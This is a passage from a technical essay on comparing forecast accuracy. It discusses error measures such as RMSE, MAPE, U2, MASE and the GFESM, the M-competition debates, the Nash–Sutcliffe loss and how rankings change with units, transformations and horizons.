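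2. Calculate Fₜ = √m × d̄ₜ / σ for each window, where σ is the long-run standard deviation of the differences.
3. Compare the largest Fₜ, ignoring sign, with a critical value.

The critical value is higher than the usual 1.96 because, with enough windows, even equally accurate forecasts will have widely different losses in some window. A plot of Fₜ also shows roughly when one forecast was more accurate. Their one-time reversal test instead checks for a single lasting change in relative accuracy, or for one forecast that was better throughout. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the average difference in losses.

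Changes in accuracy over time also affect the Diebold–Mariano test when it is used to compare average accuracy. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that, in very large samples, the test then almost never finds a difference between forecasts that are equally accurate on average. A test that so rarely finds a difference can also miss real ones.

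US inflation poses a further problem for the fluctuation test because the squared errors shrank so much. The Phillips curve's MSE was 0.64 below the naive forecast's before 1984 and 0.23 above it afterwards. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test*, an R function, estimates σ from the whole sample by default. The large errors of the 1970s inflate that estimate, which makes the naive forecast's later lead look small. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* addresses this with versions of the tests that allow the volatility of the differences to change. Ignoring such changes can produce both false findings and missed ones.

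### After 2020

Forecast errors became large again with the inflation surge of 2021–2022. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US consumer prices rose by 1.4 per cent during 2020, 7.0 per cent during 2021, 6.5 per cent during 2022, 3.4 per cent during 2023 and 2.9 per cent during 2024. A forecast that each year's inflation would equal the previous year's had an RMSE of 3.2 percentage points over 2021–2024, compared with 0.7 over 2015–2020.

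A constant forecast of 2 per cent is a natural comparison, because the Federal Reserve has aimed for that rate, on a slightly different index, since 2012. The constant forecast's RMSE was 0.6 points in 2015–2020, 15 per cent lower than the naive forecast's, and 3.5 points in 2021–2024, 8 per cent higher. The ranking reversed again, this time because of 2022, when the naive forecast missed by half a point and the constant by 4.5. Without that year, the constant would have had the lower RMSE in both periods.

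## The 1,001 series of the M-competition: averaging errors across series and the rival measures

A company with thousands of products usually wants one forecasting method that works for most of them, so it needs a score that combines many series. The M-competition, reported by Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, compared 24 methods that forecast a series from its own past. All but three ran on the full set of 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The data came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics. The forecasts extended 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

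The organisers reported five measures of accuracy, including the MSE, and noted that a method's performance could vary considerably from one measure to another. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a later summary, lists this among the competition's main conclusions.

### A ranking that rested on five series

Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, claimed that Bayesian forecasting was the most accurate method in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. According to Armstrong and Collopy's *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, also traced good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series and the effects of scale.

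Suppose that errors are typically a thousand times as large on five of the series as on the other 996, because the values in those five are larger. Each of the five then adds about a million times as much to the total squared error as an ordinary series does. Together they make up 99.98 per cent of the total, so the method that does best on those five has the lowest total.

The same thing can happen with two series. Let one be a firm's sales in cases and the other an inflation rate in per cent, and let the errors below be RMSEs over the same test period:

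| | Error, sales | Error, inflation | Average MSE | U2, sales | U2, inflation | Geometric mean of U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 90 | 2 | 4,052 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| No change | 200 | 2 | 20,002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B has the lower average MSE because its error on sales is 10 per cent smaller than A's, which lowers its MSE on that series by 1,900 squared cases. Its error on inflation is twice as large as A's, but this raises its MSE by only 3 squared percentage points. Adding squared cases to squared percentage points makes no sense. If the firm had recorded sales in thousands of cases, the average MSEs would have been 0.505 for A and 2.004 for B, so A would have had the lower average.

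The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so B's is √(0.45 × 1.00), or 0.67. By this measure A is better, whatever the units, but a firm that only needs to forecast sales should use B.

### Armstrong and Collopy's test of six measures

If the RMSE ranking depends on a few series, a different sample of series should produce a different ranking. Armstrong and Collopy tested this in 1992 with 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition. They compared six measures:

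- the RMSE, calculated over all the series in a sample;
- the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), where each error is a percentage of the outcome;
- the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE);
- the geometric mean of the relative absolute error (GMRAE);
- the median of the relative absolute error (MdRAE);
- Percent Better, the share of series on which a method beats the no-change forecast.

The relative absolute error (RAE) is the size of a method's error divided by the size of the no-change forecast's error. If the outcome is 115, a method that forecast 120 was wrong by 5 and a no-change forecast of 105 was wrong by 10, so the RAE is 0.5. For a single forecast, the RAE equals U2.

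They split the annual series into five subsamples of 18 and the quarterly series into five of about 20. Within each subsample they ranked 11 forecasting methods (13 for quarterly data) by each measure. For each measure, they then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of subsamples' rankings, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for annual and quarterly data at short and long horizons, making four tests in all.

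| Measure | Average agreement, four tests | Agreement, annual data one year ahead | Series required to match Percent Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 170 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 55 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 49 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 18 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 18 |

For quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead, the RMSE's agreement was −0.13, so the method with the lowest RMSE on one set of 20 series was no guide to which method would have the lowest RMSE on the next 20.

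The last column is less reliable than the others. Armstrong and Collopy used the formula r√(N − 1), which tests whether a rank correlation r between two rankings of N items could be due to chance. They set N to the number of series, but the items ranked were the 11 methods. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate how much more reliable a test becomes with added questions, fits the problem better. It gives about 230 series for the RMSE and 85 for the MAPE, so the RMSE does even worse.

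Reliability alone is a poor reason to choose a measure, because ranking the methods alphabetically would also give perfect agreement between subsamples. Percent Better has a milder form of this problem. It ignores the size of errors, so a method that narrowly beats the no-change forecast on 90 series and does far worse on the other 10 still scores 90 per cent.

Armstrong and Collopy therefore also checked whether the measures agreed. In one subsample of 18 annual series, the RMSE and MdRAE rankings had a correlation of −0.31, so methods that ranked well on one tended to rank poorly on the other. With all 90 series, the correlation was 0.79. The average correlation over all pairs of measures rose from 0.34 to 0.68. Much, but not all, of the disagreement between measures in small samples is therefore noise.

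They recommended the GMRAE for tuning a method's settings, because medians and Percent Better often don't respond to small improvements. For choosing between methods, they recommended the MdRAE with few series and the MdAPE with many. They advised against using the RMSE to generalise across series, but rated it good for its connection to decisions, since a business's losses depend on how many cases of stock the forecast is off by, not on the percentage error.

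The 1992 results don't apply to a single series, as the researchers pointed out. The advice against mean square error has sometimes become broader than the evidence for it. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) lists 32 principles, one of which is simply not to use mean square error, but the 1992 results support that only when series differ in scale.

### Fildes's proposal and the 1992 exchange

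Robert Fildes published a rival study in the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Fildes used monthly series from one telephone company, all of the same variable and all falling over time, and preferred the geometric root mean square error:

GRMSE = (e₁² × e₂² × … × eₙ²)^(1/2n)

Fildes compared methods by dividing one method's GRMSE by another's. The squares in the formula have no effect, because the root cancels them and leaves the geometric mean of the absolute errors. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that the relative version is the same as the GMRAE. The GRMSE gives no extra weight to large errors, despite the "mean square" in its name. Errors of 0.1 and 10 have a GRMSE of 1, the same as two errors of 1, while their RMSE is 7.1.

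Fildes's more lasting point was about when forecasts start. Armstrong and Collopy had used one starting date for each series, so a method could do well because that date happened to suit it. Fildes showed with the telephone data that the ranking of methods depended on the starting date, and recommended averaging over many dates. In a later exchange, *Commentaries on "Generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"* (Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues, 1998), Koehler said the measures used in a follow-up study were of limited value, and Fildes and co-authors again recommended multiple starting dates.

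The journal printed five commentaries on the 1992 papers and a reply from each side. In their reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) accepted most but not all of the comments.

Chatfield agreed that averaging raw MSEs across series could be disastrous and thought people should disregard the M-competition's MSE results, but saw nothing wrong with the MSE for a single series. Dennis Ahlburg looked at 17 papers on population forecasting and found that ten used the MAPE, four the RMSE and three Theil's U, with some using several. None gave a reason for its choice. Ahlburg also placed less weight on agreement between measures, since measures with different aims ought to disagree. Fildes made the same objection, arguing that agreement between measures reveals more about the data than about whether a measure is valid.

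Stephen Taylor wrote that finance researchers forecast the logarithms of prices. An error in a logarithm is roughly a percentage error, so differences in scale between series don't distort the RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy had replaced any RAE above 10 with 10, and any below 0.01 with 0.01. Taylor objected to discarding extreme errors because violent price movements are real and costly.

Patrick Thompson doubted that the results applied to other data, because the M-competition's organisers had chosen series to cover a wide range, not at random, so there was no population to generalise to. Armstrong and Collopy replied that similar conclusions about forecasting methods had held in four other data sets, and that research of this kind would be pointless if nobody could generalise from it. Their reply is reasonable for conclusions about methods, but they had not repeated their test of error measures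 on other data. They offered to help anyone who wanted to do so.

Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy objected to the search for a best measure. They wanted forecasters to study the full set of pairs of forecasts and outcomes, which can show, for example, that high forecasts tend to be too high. Armstrong and Collopy replied that in three years of developing a forecasting system they had made about 500 runs and produced several thousand summary statistics, and they doubted that more would have improved their decisions. They also feared that people with many measures would pick those that supported their existing beliefs, as the M-competition's organisers had done in a published debate. This is a good reason to choose measures in advance, but forecasters could still choose several.

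Thompson noticed that all three proposals used relative errors. Thompson's own was the logarithm of the relative MSE, averaged across series. When the benchmark is a no-change forecast, this ranks methods in the same order as the geometric mean of U2. Armstrong and Collopy's version adds up a method's absolute errors over all horizons before dividing. For a single series, it also gives much the same result as U2. Across the annual series, the two measures ranked methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.

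In a survey that Armstrong and Collopy cited, only 2 per cent of the 145 forecasting experts preferred U2 for comparisons across series. They also counted 185 citations, between 1981 and 1991, of two books in which Theil discusses the measure, and at least two thirds came from academic economists. They guessed that so few people used U2 because it is hard to explain. Its name doesn't describe what it measures, as "relative absolute error" (RAE) does, and its formula contains squares. They admitted that they had trouble remembering it themselves. After developing the RAE, they searched the literature for earlier versions and rediscovered U2 in a book that Armstrong had written.

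The explanation is plausible, but it rests on their own experience, not a test. Ahlburg found U2 easy to interpret. Having two coefficients called U probably made U2 harder to understand.

### Percentage errors

A percentage error divides the error by the outcome, so errors in forecasting sales of cars and of matches can go into the same average. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was a main measure in the M-competition, and most textbooks recommended it.

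The first problem with the MAPE is that when the outcome is zero, any forecast except zero has an infinite percentage error. This happens, for example, when a shop sells no umbrellas on a dry day. Some software leaves such days out, which hides any errors the forecaster made on them. Outcomes close to zero can also produce very large percentage errors. The M-competition's organisers excluded a few series with MAPEs above 1,000 per cent. Like U1, the MAPE also changes when a change of units moves the zero point.

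The second problem is asymmetry, which favours methods that forecast low. If a quantity can't be negative, the worst possible underforecast is zero, an error of 100 per cent, but the error of an overforecast has no limit. Forecasting 150 when the outcome is 100 is an error of 50 per cent, while forecasting 100 when the outcome is 150 is an error of 33 per cent.

The symmetric MAPE, used in the M3-competition of 2000, divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome. This creates an asymmetry in the other direction, with a larger percentage error for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. With an outcome of 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5 per cent and a forecast of 90 an error of 10.5 per cent. Hyndman and Koehler add that the symmetric MAPE can be negative when the data are negative.

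Dividing by the average of the whole series avoids most problems with zeros. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) describes a version that divides the MSE by the squared average of the training data, the data used to fit the model. This works for series that stay around the same level. When a series has a trend, adding older or newer observations changes the average and therefore the score.

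### Relative and scaled errors

The RAE fails when the no-change forecast is almost exactly right. In Armstrong and Collopy's quarterly data, 3.3 per cent of the one-quarter-ahead RAEs were above 10 and 0.8 per cent were below 0.01. Adding up the errors over all horizons before dividing reduced the combined share of these extreme values from 4.1 to 0.7 per cent.

Hyndman and Koehler explain that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. The average of such ratios doesn't converge as more series are added, because enormous ratios keep occurring. When a series repeats a value, the no-change error is exactly zero, and if the method's forecast is also exactly right, the ratio is 0/0.

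U2 has the same weakness in a milder form, since it divides by an average of several no-change errors. It also requires several forecasts of the same series. If a competition has only one forecast of each series at each horizon, a separate U2 for each series and horizon is again a single ratio.

Hyndman and Koehler's solution was to take the denominator from the training data. For n training observations, the mean absolute scaled error is

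MASE = MAE of the forecasts / [ (1/(n − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| ]

where the sum runs over the training data. The root mean squared scaled error does the same with squares:

RMSSE = √{ MSE of the forecasts / [ (1/(n − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² ] }

Suppose the training data are 10, 12, 11 and 13. The changes are 2, −1 and 2, with an average size of 1.67 and an average square of 3. If a method makes errors of 1 and 2, its MAE is 1.5 and its MSE is 2.5. Its MASE is 1.5/1.67, or 0.90, and its RMSSE is √(2.5/3), or 0.91.

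These measures are undefined only if every training observation is the same. Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three series: one from the M3-competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant. Because of zeros and repeated values, only the MASE worked for all three. In *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, Hyndman (2006) recommended it especially for products that sell only occasionally.

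*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) shows that the MASE can also be used with the Diebold–Mariano test. On a single series, scaling divides every difference in loss by the same constant, which cancels from the test statistic. Various other measures lack the statistical properties that the test requires.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of the no-change forecast one period ahead in the training data. A forecast twelve months ahead can therefore have a MASE of 2 and still be much better than the no-change forecast over the same twelve months, although readers often take a MASE of 1 to mean "as accurate as no change".

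Scaled errors also mislead when a series becomes calmer or more volatile. For US inflation in 1984–2004, the autoregression's RMSE four quarters ahead was 0.62, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 0.58. Dividing both by the naive forecast's RMSE from 1970–1983, which was 1.95, gives 0.32 and 0.30. Both look excellent, and the 0.32 alone doesn't show that the autoregression was less accurate than the naive forecast.

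| Measure | Each error divided by | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | the outcome | zeros; favours low forecasts |
| RAE | the no-change error for the same outcome | tiny denominators |
| U2 | the RMSE of no change over the test period | calm test periods; requires several forecasts |
| MASE | the average size of changes in the training data | changes in volatility |
| RMSSE | the root mean square of changes in the training data | changes in volatility; sensitive to single large errors |

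The M5 competition of 2020 used the RMSSE to score forecasts of Walmart's daily sales. Contestants forecast 28 days of sales for 42,840 series, from single products in single stores up to the company's total. Many of the product series consisted mostly of zeros. The organisers used squared errors because a forecast of zero can have the lowest absolute error for such series. They started the scaling period at each product's first sale so that the zeros before its launch did not shrink the denominator.

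The M5's organisers first removed the units, then weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, a measure of size that matters to a retailer. In the M-competition, size had decided the MSE ranking only because of whatever units the data came in.

### Averaging 0.5 and 2

Averaging the ratios from different series with an arithmetic mean can make each of two methods look worse than the other. If a method has half the RMSE of the no-change forecast on one series and double on another, its U2s are 0.5 and 2. Their mean is 1.25, which suggests that the method is 25 per cent worse than the no-change forecast. If the method is the benchmark instead, the no-change forecast's ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is also 1.25, so the no-change forecast appears to be 25 per cent worse than the method.

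They can't both be true. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in either direction. The arithmetic mean favours whichever forecast is the benchmark, because an improvement can lower a ratio only from 1 to 0, while a bad result can raise it without limit.

Using squared errors makes this worse. The relative MSEs in the example are 0.25 and 4, and their arithmetic mean is 2.125. The square root of that is 1.46, compared with 1.25 when the unsquared ratios are averaged. The geometric mean of the relative MSEs is still 1.

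The arithmetic mean can also reverse the ranking of two methods when only the benchmark's error changes. In the example with sales and inflation, A's mean U2 is 0.50 and B's is 0.73. If the no-change forecast had missed sales by 10 cases instead of 200, the means would have been 5.25 for A and 5.00 for B, and B would have ranked first. The ratio of B's geometric mean to A's is 1.34 in both cases, because the benchmark's error cancels out.

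The average U2 of about 1.04 for exchange-rate models is an arithmetic mean, and the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.23. If their logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution, their geometric mean is about 1.02. Some of the models' apparent disadvantage therefore comes from using an arithmetic mean.

A single perfect forecast makes the geometric mean of the errors zero, and one near-perfect forecast can offset many poor ones. The geometric mean also gives equal weight to every halving of an error, so reducing an error from 40 cases to 20 counts as much as reducing it from 2 to 1. For this reason, Armstrong and Collopy considered relative errors a poor guide for managers.

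### The Nash–Sutcliffe loss

Dividing by a benchmark's error can also change which forecast has the lowest expected score. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, proved this for a relative MSE that is common in the study of rivers:

L = Σ (yₜ − fₜ)² / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

The benchmark is ȳ, the average outcome over the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Hydrologists usually report 1 − L, called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and average it over many rivers.

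For one river whose flow has already happened, L, like U2, ranks models exactly as the MSE does. But a forecaster doesn't know the denominator when making the forecast, because it depends on the outcomes. Write w for 1 divided by the denominator. The expected loss is then

E[ w Σ (yₜ − fₜ)² ]

Setting its derivative with respect to fₜ to zero gives E[w(yₜ − fₜ)] = 0, so the best forecast is

fₜ = E[w yₜ] / E[w]

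This is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, with more weight on calm outcomes than on volatile ones. It equals the ordinary mean only if w and yₜ are uncorrelated.

Suppose a river's flow over the next two months will be 1 and 3 if the season is dry, or 4 and 10 if it is wet, with equal probability. The mean forecast is 2.5 and 6.5. The denominator of L is 2 in a dry season and 18 in a wet one, so the dry season gets nine times the weight. The forecast with the lowest expected L is 0.9 times the dry flows plus 0.1 times the wet flows, which is 1.3 and 3.7.

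| Forecast | Expected MSE | L if dry | L if wet | Expected L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 6.5 (the mean) | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0.81 | 4.03 |
| 1.3 and 3.7 | 11.89 | 0.29 | 2.61 | 1.45 |

The second forecast is much better by average L, but its expected MSE is 64 per cent higher. It gives almost no weight to the possibility of a wet season, which is dangerous if the forecast is used for flood protection.

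Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that the mean and the weighted forecast are the same when the possible outcomes are symmetric around a constant level. The two can also converge for long series if the spread within a series becomes predictable. In simulations with 10,000 series of 100 observations each, they were almost equally good by either measure when the data followed normal distributions. With skewed data whose average varied over time, the mean had an average L of 1.23 and the weighted forecast 0.96, although the mean's squared error was slightly lower.

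Even when series are long, one of them can receive most of the weight. Tyralis and Papacharalampous took daily flows for ten French rivers over 20 years (7,303 days) and calculated one shared value for each day, as if forecasting the same flow for every river. The calmest river received 54 per cent of the total weight in the Nash–Sutcliffe version, and each of the other nine received less than 10 per cent. The weighted values averaged 0.81 millimetres a day, against 1.28 for the ordinary mean, and were lower on 98 per cent of days. Compared with the ordinary mean, their average L was lower (0.64 against 1.09), but their squared error was 43 per cent higher.

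The effect was much smaller in a realistic forecasting task. Tyralis and Papacharalampous fitted one model to all ten rivers to forecast the next day's flow, once by minimising squared error and once by minimising average L. On ten later years of data, the version fitted by squared error had a squared error only 0.09 per cent lower than the other's, while the version fitted by average L had an average L 8 per cent lower. The weights matter less here because yesterday's flow leaves little uncertainty about today's.

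Their general theorem covers any weight that depends on the outcomes. An average of relative MSEs against no change therefore has the same problem if the no-change errors come from the test period. Taking the denominator from the training data avoids this problem, because the forecaster then knows the weight in advance, and the conditional mean again has the lowest expected squared scaled error. The RMSSE, however, takes a square root for each series before averaging. This reduces the influence of series with large errors, so the conditional mean may not have the lowest expected RMSSE.

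## Levels, changes and longer horizons: one set of forecasts, several rankings

Even for a single series in fixed units, the forecaster with the lower MSE for levels can have the higher MSE for changes. Suppose a price index stands at 100 and then rises to 101 and 102. Forecaster A predicts 100 and 101, and forecaster B predicts 100.5 and 102.5.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's error, level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
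| B's error, level | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| A's error, change | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B's error, change | 0.5 | −1 | 0.625 |

In the second period, B is closer to the level of prices, but A predicts the change exactly. A missed the first rise and got the second one right, so its early error remains in its level forecast but not in its forecast of the change. B went from half a point too low to half a point too high, so it predicted a rise of 2 instead of 1. Averaged over both periods, B is still more accurate on levels and A on changes.

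Each ranking is right for a different purpose. A landlord whose rents follow the index needs an accurate forecast of the level, while a central bank that cares about inflation in the second period needs an accurate forecast of the change. The rankings can conflict only from the second period on, because both forecasters start from the known value of 100, so in the first period an error in the level is an equal error in the change.

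### The same model in levels and in changes

Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that this is a problem for comparing models. One method can be the most accurate for levels, yet lose to a second method for changes and to a third for some combination of the variables. The choice between these is often arbitrary, because a linear model is the same model in any of them. Take

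yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is unpredictable noise. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (a − 1) yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Estimating either equation by least squares gives the same a, residuals and forecasts. But if a is known, the two-step error is ε₂ + aε₁ for the level and ε₂ + (a − 1)ε₁ for the change, so the MSEs differ.

The general argument, as Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, restate it, covers several variables at once. Let eₕ be the list of errors in forecasting each variable h periods ahead, and let

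Vₕ = E[eₕeₕ′]

This matrix has the variables' MSEs on its diagonal and the average products of their errors elsewhere. Researchers usually add up the diagonal, which gives the trace, but some use the determinant instead.

One can rewrite a model by combining variables from the same period, for example by replacing income and consumption with consumption and saving. This multiplies the errors by a matrix L whose determinant is 1 or −1, so Vₕ becomes LVₕL′. The determinant of Vₕ stays the same, but the trace can change. Suppose A's errors are 1 for income and 1 for consumption, and B's are 0.5 and −0.5. The total squared error for income and consumption is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks higher. Saving is income minus consumption, so A's error for saving is 0 and B's is 1. The total for consumption and saving is therefore 1 for A and 1.25 for B, and A ranks higher.

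Switching from levels to changes causes more trouble. The error in the change is eₕ − eₕ₋₁, and its matrix is

Vₕ + Vₕ₋₁ − C − C′, where C = E[eₕeₕ₋₁′]

Vₕ contains no information about C, the link between errors at neighbouring horizons. So neither the trace nor the determinant of Vₕ stays the same when h is 2 or more.

### The GFESM

Clements and Hendry's solution was to include the missing products. They stack the errors at all horizons up to h in one long list, E = (e₁, e₂, …, eₕ), and calculate

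GFESM = | E[EE′] |

The name stands for generalised forecast-error second moment, and the vertical bars denote the determinant. For one variable and two horizons, V₁ and V₂ are simply the two MSEs, C is the average product of the errors, and the GFESM is V₁V₂ − C². Switching to changes replaces V₂ with V₁ + V₂ − 2C and C with C − V₁, which gives

V₁(V₁ + V₂ − 2C) − (C − V₁)² = V₁V₂ − C²

The GFESM is the same for levels and changes, so both must give the same ranking. Clements and Hendry also tried it in simulations of several forecasting methods and concluded that it avoided misleading outcomes.

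However, the GFESM can be low even when the errors are large. If a forecaster's two errors are always equal, then V₁ = V₂ = C and the GFESM is 0, whatever the size of the errors. It is also 0 for both A and B in the price example, because each has only one pair of errors and one pair always gives V₁V₂ = C².

Other critics objected to the weight the GFESM gives to one-step forecasts. If a forecaster knows the true model, the GFESM depends only on the one-step errors, however many horizons it covers. Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, trace this objection to Robert Engle in 1993 and to later work by De Gooijer and Vidiella-i-Anguera. Hendry and Martinez reply that the GFESM does not depend only on one-step errors when the forecaster has to estimate the model, and that the trace also depends only on those errors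 when the model is known.

The reply is correct about known models, but the GFESM and the trace can still rank poor forecasts differently. Let a be 0.9 in the equation above, with noise of variance 1, and compare two simple forecasts over horizons 1 to 24:

| Forecast | MSE, one step | Average MSE, 1–24 steps | GFESM, 1–24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.05 | 6.89 | 2.26 |
| Long-run mean | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

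Over h horizons, the long-run mean has the lower average MSE once h reaches 14, but the no-change forecast has the lower GFESM until h reaches 81. The GFESM of the no-change forecast is 1 + h(1 − a)/(1 + a), while that of the long-run mean is 1/(1 − a²) for every h. Someone who needs forecasts two years ahead from monthly data should not choose between these two by GFESM.

Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that Clements and Hendry had ignored other important criteria, that the simulations had no obvious connection to real data, and that earlier studies had shown the mean squared error to be a bad basis for comparisons.

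The objection about other criteria is the strongest. It is convenient for a measure to stay the same when someone rewrites the model, but such a measure can still be of little use for making decisions. The simulations matter less because this invariance follows from algebra.

The appeal to earlier studies is weaker than it looks, because the evidence they cite from *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* concerns averages that a few series with large numbers can dominate. A determinant doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies every model's GFESM by the same constant. For example, the two methods that forecast a firm's sales and an inflation rate have RMSEs of 100 and 1 for method A and 90 and 2 for method B. If the errors for the two series are uncorrelated, the one-step GFESM is the product of the MSEs, which is 10,000 for A and 32,400 for B. Recording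 sales in thousands of cases divides both by a million, so A still ranks first, as it did by the geometric mean of U2. But the GFESM uses squared errors, so a single very large error can still distort it.

The main practical obstacle to using the GFESM is the amount of data it needs. The estimated GFESM is 0 whenever the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecasts. Hoffman and Rasche had this problem in 1996, with 80 stacked errors (five variables at 16 horizons) and as few as 28 forecasts. They avoided it by assuming that errors in different variables were uncorrelated, which discards much of what the GFESM is meant to measure.

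Hendry and Martinez simulated two variables at four horizons with only six forecasts. The true GFESM averaged 1.21, and the standard estimate was 0. Their own method, which estimates the matrix in two steps from different parts of the sample, averaged between 0.02 and 1.09, depending on how they divided the sample. Transforming the errors also changes its estimates, so the method loses some of the invariance that was the reason for using the GFESM.

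Clements and Hendry themselves write in their 2010 chapter that apart from its invariance the GFESM is "not especially compelling", and they use simpler measures. Hendry nevertheless returned to it in the 2016 paper with Martinez, which defends it against its critics and tries to make it work with fewer forecasts. Comparing models on both levels and changes is probably more useful than relying on a single number that hides the difference.

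### A perfect model at different distances

A model's scores also depend on how far ahead it forecasts, and different measures can move in opposite directions. This happens even when the forecaster knows the model exactly. Take the same equation, with noise of variance 1 and a between 0 and 1. Applying it h times gives

yₜ₊ₕ = aʰyₜ + εₜ₊ₕ + aεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + aʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The best forecast is aʰyₜ, because nobody can predict the noise. The remaining terms are its error, so

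MSE = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ʰ⁻² = (1 − a²ʰ) / (1 − a²)

The no-change forecast is yₜ. Over a long run, y has a variance of 1/(1 − a²), and the correlation between values h periods apart is aʰ. The average squared change over h periods is therefore 2(1 − aʰ)/(1 − a²), and

relative MSE against no change = (1 − a²ʰ) / [2(1 − aʰ)] = (1 + aʰ) / 2

U2 is the square root of this. A forecaster can also predict the long-run mean, here 0, in every period. The MSE of that forecast is the variance of y, so

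relative MSE against the long-run mean = 1 − a²ʰ

The last step is to work out the same model's accuracy for the change in the final period, from h − 1 to h. Subtracting the error at h − 1 from the error at h leaves

MSE of the change = 1 + (1 − a)(1 − a²ʰ⁻²) / (1 + a)

For U2 the benchmark is again the no-change forecast, which predicts a change of zero in every period. With a = 0.9, the results are:

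| Horizon | MSE, level | U2, level | MSE relative to long-run mean, level | MSE, change | U2, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.23 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

As the horizon lengthens from 1 to 12 steps, the MSE for the level rises almost fivefold, while U2 improves from 0.97 to 0.80. The ratio to the long-run mean gets much worse, and U2 for the change rises to almost exactly 1. All of these numbers come from the same model, and no forecaster could improve on its forecasts at any horizon.

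U2 for the level falls at longer horizons because the error of the no-change forecast grows faster than the model's. If y is unusually high today, the no-change forecast is that it will be just as high in two years, when most of the excess will have disappeared. The MSE of the no-change forecast approaches twice the variance of y, and that of the best forecast approaches the variance itself, so U2 approaches √0.5, or 0.71. The ratio of the model's error to the error from forecasting the long-run mean rises because today's value becomes less informative as the horizon lengthens.

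A good U2 at a long horizon can therefore reflect very little foresight. At 24 steps, the best forecast has a U2 of 0.735, and a constant forecast of the long-run mean has 0.737. At 12 steps, the constant forecast has a U2 of 0.83. The best possible one-step forecast has a U2 of 0.97, so comparing U2 across these horizons would wrongly make the constant forecast look better.

This may help explain why the exchange-rate models in Jackson and Magkonis's survey did slightly better against the random walk at longer horizons. A slow return to a long-run level would lower U2 even if the models contained no more information about the distant future than about the near future.

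Averaging over horizons does not remove the problem, because the average depends on which horizons it includes. With a = 0.9, the last six horizons contribute almost two thirds of an MSE averaged over horizons 1 to 12. A method that is excellent one month ahead and mediocre a year ahead could easily rank below one with the opposite record.

### How far ahead forecasts are useful

The ratio to the long-run mean gives a rough limit on how far ahead it is worth forecasting. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, considers calling an event forecastable if a method can predict it with a lower expected loss than the historical mean. In the example, the best forecast always meets this criterion, but the margin soon becomes negligible. The forecast's MSE comes within 5 per cent of the long-run mean's after 3 periods if a is 0.5, 15 if a is 0.9 and 150 if a is 0.99.

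Hendry points out that such a definition is ambiguous, because the answer depends on how the forecaster expresses the series. The level of share prices is easy to predict in this sense, since tomorrow's price will be close to today's and may be far from the historical average, but the change may be completely unpredictable. For a = 0.9, the useful horizon is about 15 periods for the level but at most one for the change, because even one step ahead the best forecast of the change has an MSE only 5 per cent lower than a forecast of no change.

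Small gains would also be hard to establish from test data. At 12 steps the model's MSE is 8 per cent below the constant's. By Ashley's figures, a gain of that size takes more than a hundred test periods to distinguish from chance, and forecasts 12 steps ahead need even more because their errors overlap.

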